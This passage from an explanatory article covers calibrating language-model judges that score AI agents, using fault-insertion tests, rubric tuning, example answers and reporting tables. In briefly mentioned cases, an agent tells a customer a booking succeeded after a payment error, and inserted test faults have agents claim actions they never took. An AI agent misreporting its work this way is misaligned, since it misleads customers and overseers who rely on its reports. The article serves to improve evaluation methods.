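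Each model needs its own expert grades, which makes the method expensive for a large pool. A compromise is to estimate each model's offset separately, then move it towards the pool's average, moving it further when the model has fewer grades. Suppose true offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the differences between judge and expert scores on individual attempts have a standard deviation of 15. If a model with ten grades appears to have an offset of +10, the best estimate is about +4. This makes good use of small samples, but it would undercorrect a new type of model whose offset was far outside the usual range, as happened with the first reasoning models.

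### Testing the judge on work of known quality

The evaluator can do some calibration without experts by creating attempts of known quality. For example, a verified solution should get full marks, and removing a required part should lower its score by the value of that part.

Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows why each damaged attempt needs to be compared with its undamaged original. Mohammadi wrote a program that handled customer-support requests correctly, then inserted one fault into each of 300 copies of its runs. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

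A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs with these four types of fault, but it flagged the original runs just as often because the text it read was identical. Mohammadi calls the difference between the two rates *paired discrimination*, and here it was zero. When the same model (Qwen2.5 14B) saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99 percent of the faults without distinguishing them from clean work.

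The step-checking judge also missed most invented promises. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that nothing in the record mentioned, and the judge flagged only nine. The promises were worded in four ways. The judge caught one wording all eight times it was used, but caught the other three only once in a combined 42 runs. An evaluator should therefore vary the wording of inserted faults.

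Repeating the test with newer software for running the model also made the judge less strict. On the same text, the reply-only judge's detection rates for the four fault types fell to between 20 and 26 percent, and its false alarms on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. A calibration can therefore become inaccurate even if the judge model and prompt stay the same.

Testing the judge on inserted faults doesn't fully replace expert grading, because models fail in less tidy ways. The step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 inserted cases of stopping too early, but only 6 of 13 runs in which a real agent stopped too early.

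### Changing the rubric or adding example answers

An evaluator can also try to make the judge's standard more accurate instead of correcting the scores afterwards. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark customer-service runs with known outcomes, then had a language model revise the judge's rubric after seeing which runs the judge had got wrong. They repeated this and kept the version whose marks best matched the known outcomes of a separate set of runs.

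On 52 new failed runs, the judge made 9 false passes with the original rubric and 6 with the revised one. That is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe the new count as roughly half the old one. A difference of three runs could easily be chance (p = 0.25). In one of the three runs that changed, the booking tool had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

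With either rubric, the judge also rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs. The revised rubric therefore gave a sensitivity of 20 percent and a false-pass rate of 11.5 percent. The correction formula would divide by the difference, 0.085. That would multiply any error in the reported solve rate by about 12, so no calibration sample of practical size could make the corrected rate reliable.

On a second benchmark, in which agents shopped for products and earned partial credit, the revised rubric raised the rank correlation with the true scores from 0.37 to 0.41 but increased the average error by about 5 points out of 100. An evaluator who tunes a rubric should check both measures, because a change that improves one can worsen the other.

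Example answers had the opposite effect in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Five language models gave 55 sets of short physics essays marks out of 100, and the researchers averaged the models' marks. With no guidance, these averages differed from the human markers' averages by 13.4 marks. Adding the course's marking guidance reduced the difference only to 12.9, but adding five human-marked sets of essays, ranging from weak to strong, reduced it to 3.2.

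The rank correlation with the human marks was 0.09 without guidance and 0.03 with the examples, so neither version ranked the essays as the humans did. The examples seem to have taught the models what marks to expect. Their marks rose towards the human average and bunched together, with a standard deviation of 4.3 compared with 6.1 for the humans. A marker who ignored the essays and gave each one about 65 would also have had a small average error.

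The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking (the average correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05), so the study can't show whether the models' ranking was wrong. It does show that a small average error is poor evidence of good judgement when most of the work deserves similar marks.

Wrong reference answers can also shift the level of a judge's scores. Yeadon and colleagues had the models mark 1,151 structured physics questions twice, once with the correct solution and once with a solution containing a deliberate error, such as a changed sign. The average error rose from 8 to 32 percent of the available marks, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.89 to 0.77. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation could easily miss the faulty answer key.

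### Does accuracy on single attempts predict both kinds of error?

An evaluator who can't calibrate every model might hope that a judge with high accuracy on single attempts will also get rankings and solve rates right. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested this with 931 attempts at smartphone tasks that people had marked as successes or failures. They combined six judging methods with five language models to make 30 judges. For each judge, they compared its success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark with the rates from the human marks. They then calculated how well several measures of judge quality predicted the accuracy of the ranking and success rates.

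| Measure of judge quality | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall (the share of successes accepted) | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision (the share of accepted attempts that were successes) | 0.00 | −0.22 |

Accurate judges tended to produce better rankings and more accurate success rates, so testing a judge on single attempts is worthwhile. But recall predicted rankings much better than it predicted errors in success rates, probably because a lenient judge can accept nearly every successful attempt and still overstate every agent's success rate. The 24 combinations came from six benchmarks of different difficulty, which may have made them easier to rank than agents tested on the same tasks.

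Two judges with the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. On one benchmark, judges built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both right 88.8 percent of the time. When the GPT-5.2 judge accepted an attempt, it was right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for the more lenient Qwen judge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a judge according to its use. For correcting solve rates, the false-positive and false-negative rates are more useful than accuracy, which doesn't show the direction of the error.

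### What to publish beside the correlation

This invented example shows the minimum a reader would need to interpret a judge's scores. The evaluator had experts grade 35 failures from each of six models.

| What to publish | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with capability | 0.94 across six models (95% interval 0.38 to 0.99) |
| Mean difference from the experts | 20 points too high (18 to 22) |
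| Limits of agreement for single attempts | −9 to 49 points |
| Slope against the experts' scores | 0.9 |
| Largest model-specific offset | +7 points for model F (about 2 to 12) |
| False-pass rate at the chosen pass mark | 9% for model A, 47% for model F |
| Difference between two experts on the same attempts | 6 points on average, on 60 attempts |

The evaluator should publish a table of each model's offset, false-pass rate, number of graded attempts, and scores before and after correction. If the judge also grades successful attempts, the table should include the judge's sensitivity. Readers also need the judge's exact version, prompt and rubric, the software that ran it, and the date of the calibration.

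Publishing the paired scores would be even better, since readers could then calculate the error rates at a different pass mark or leave out a model they consider unusual.
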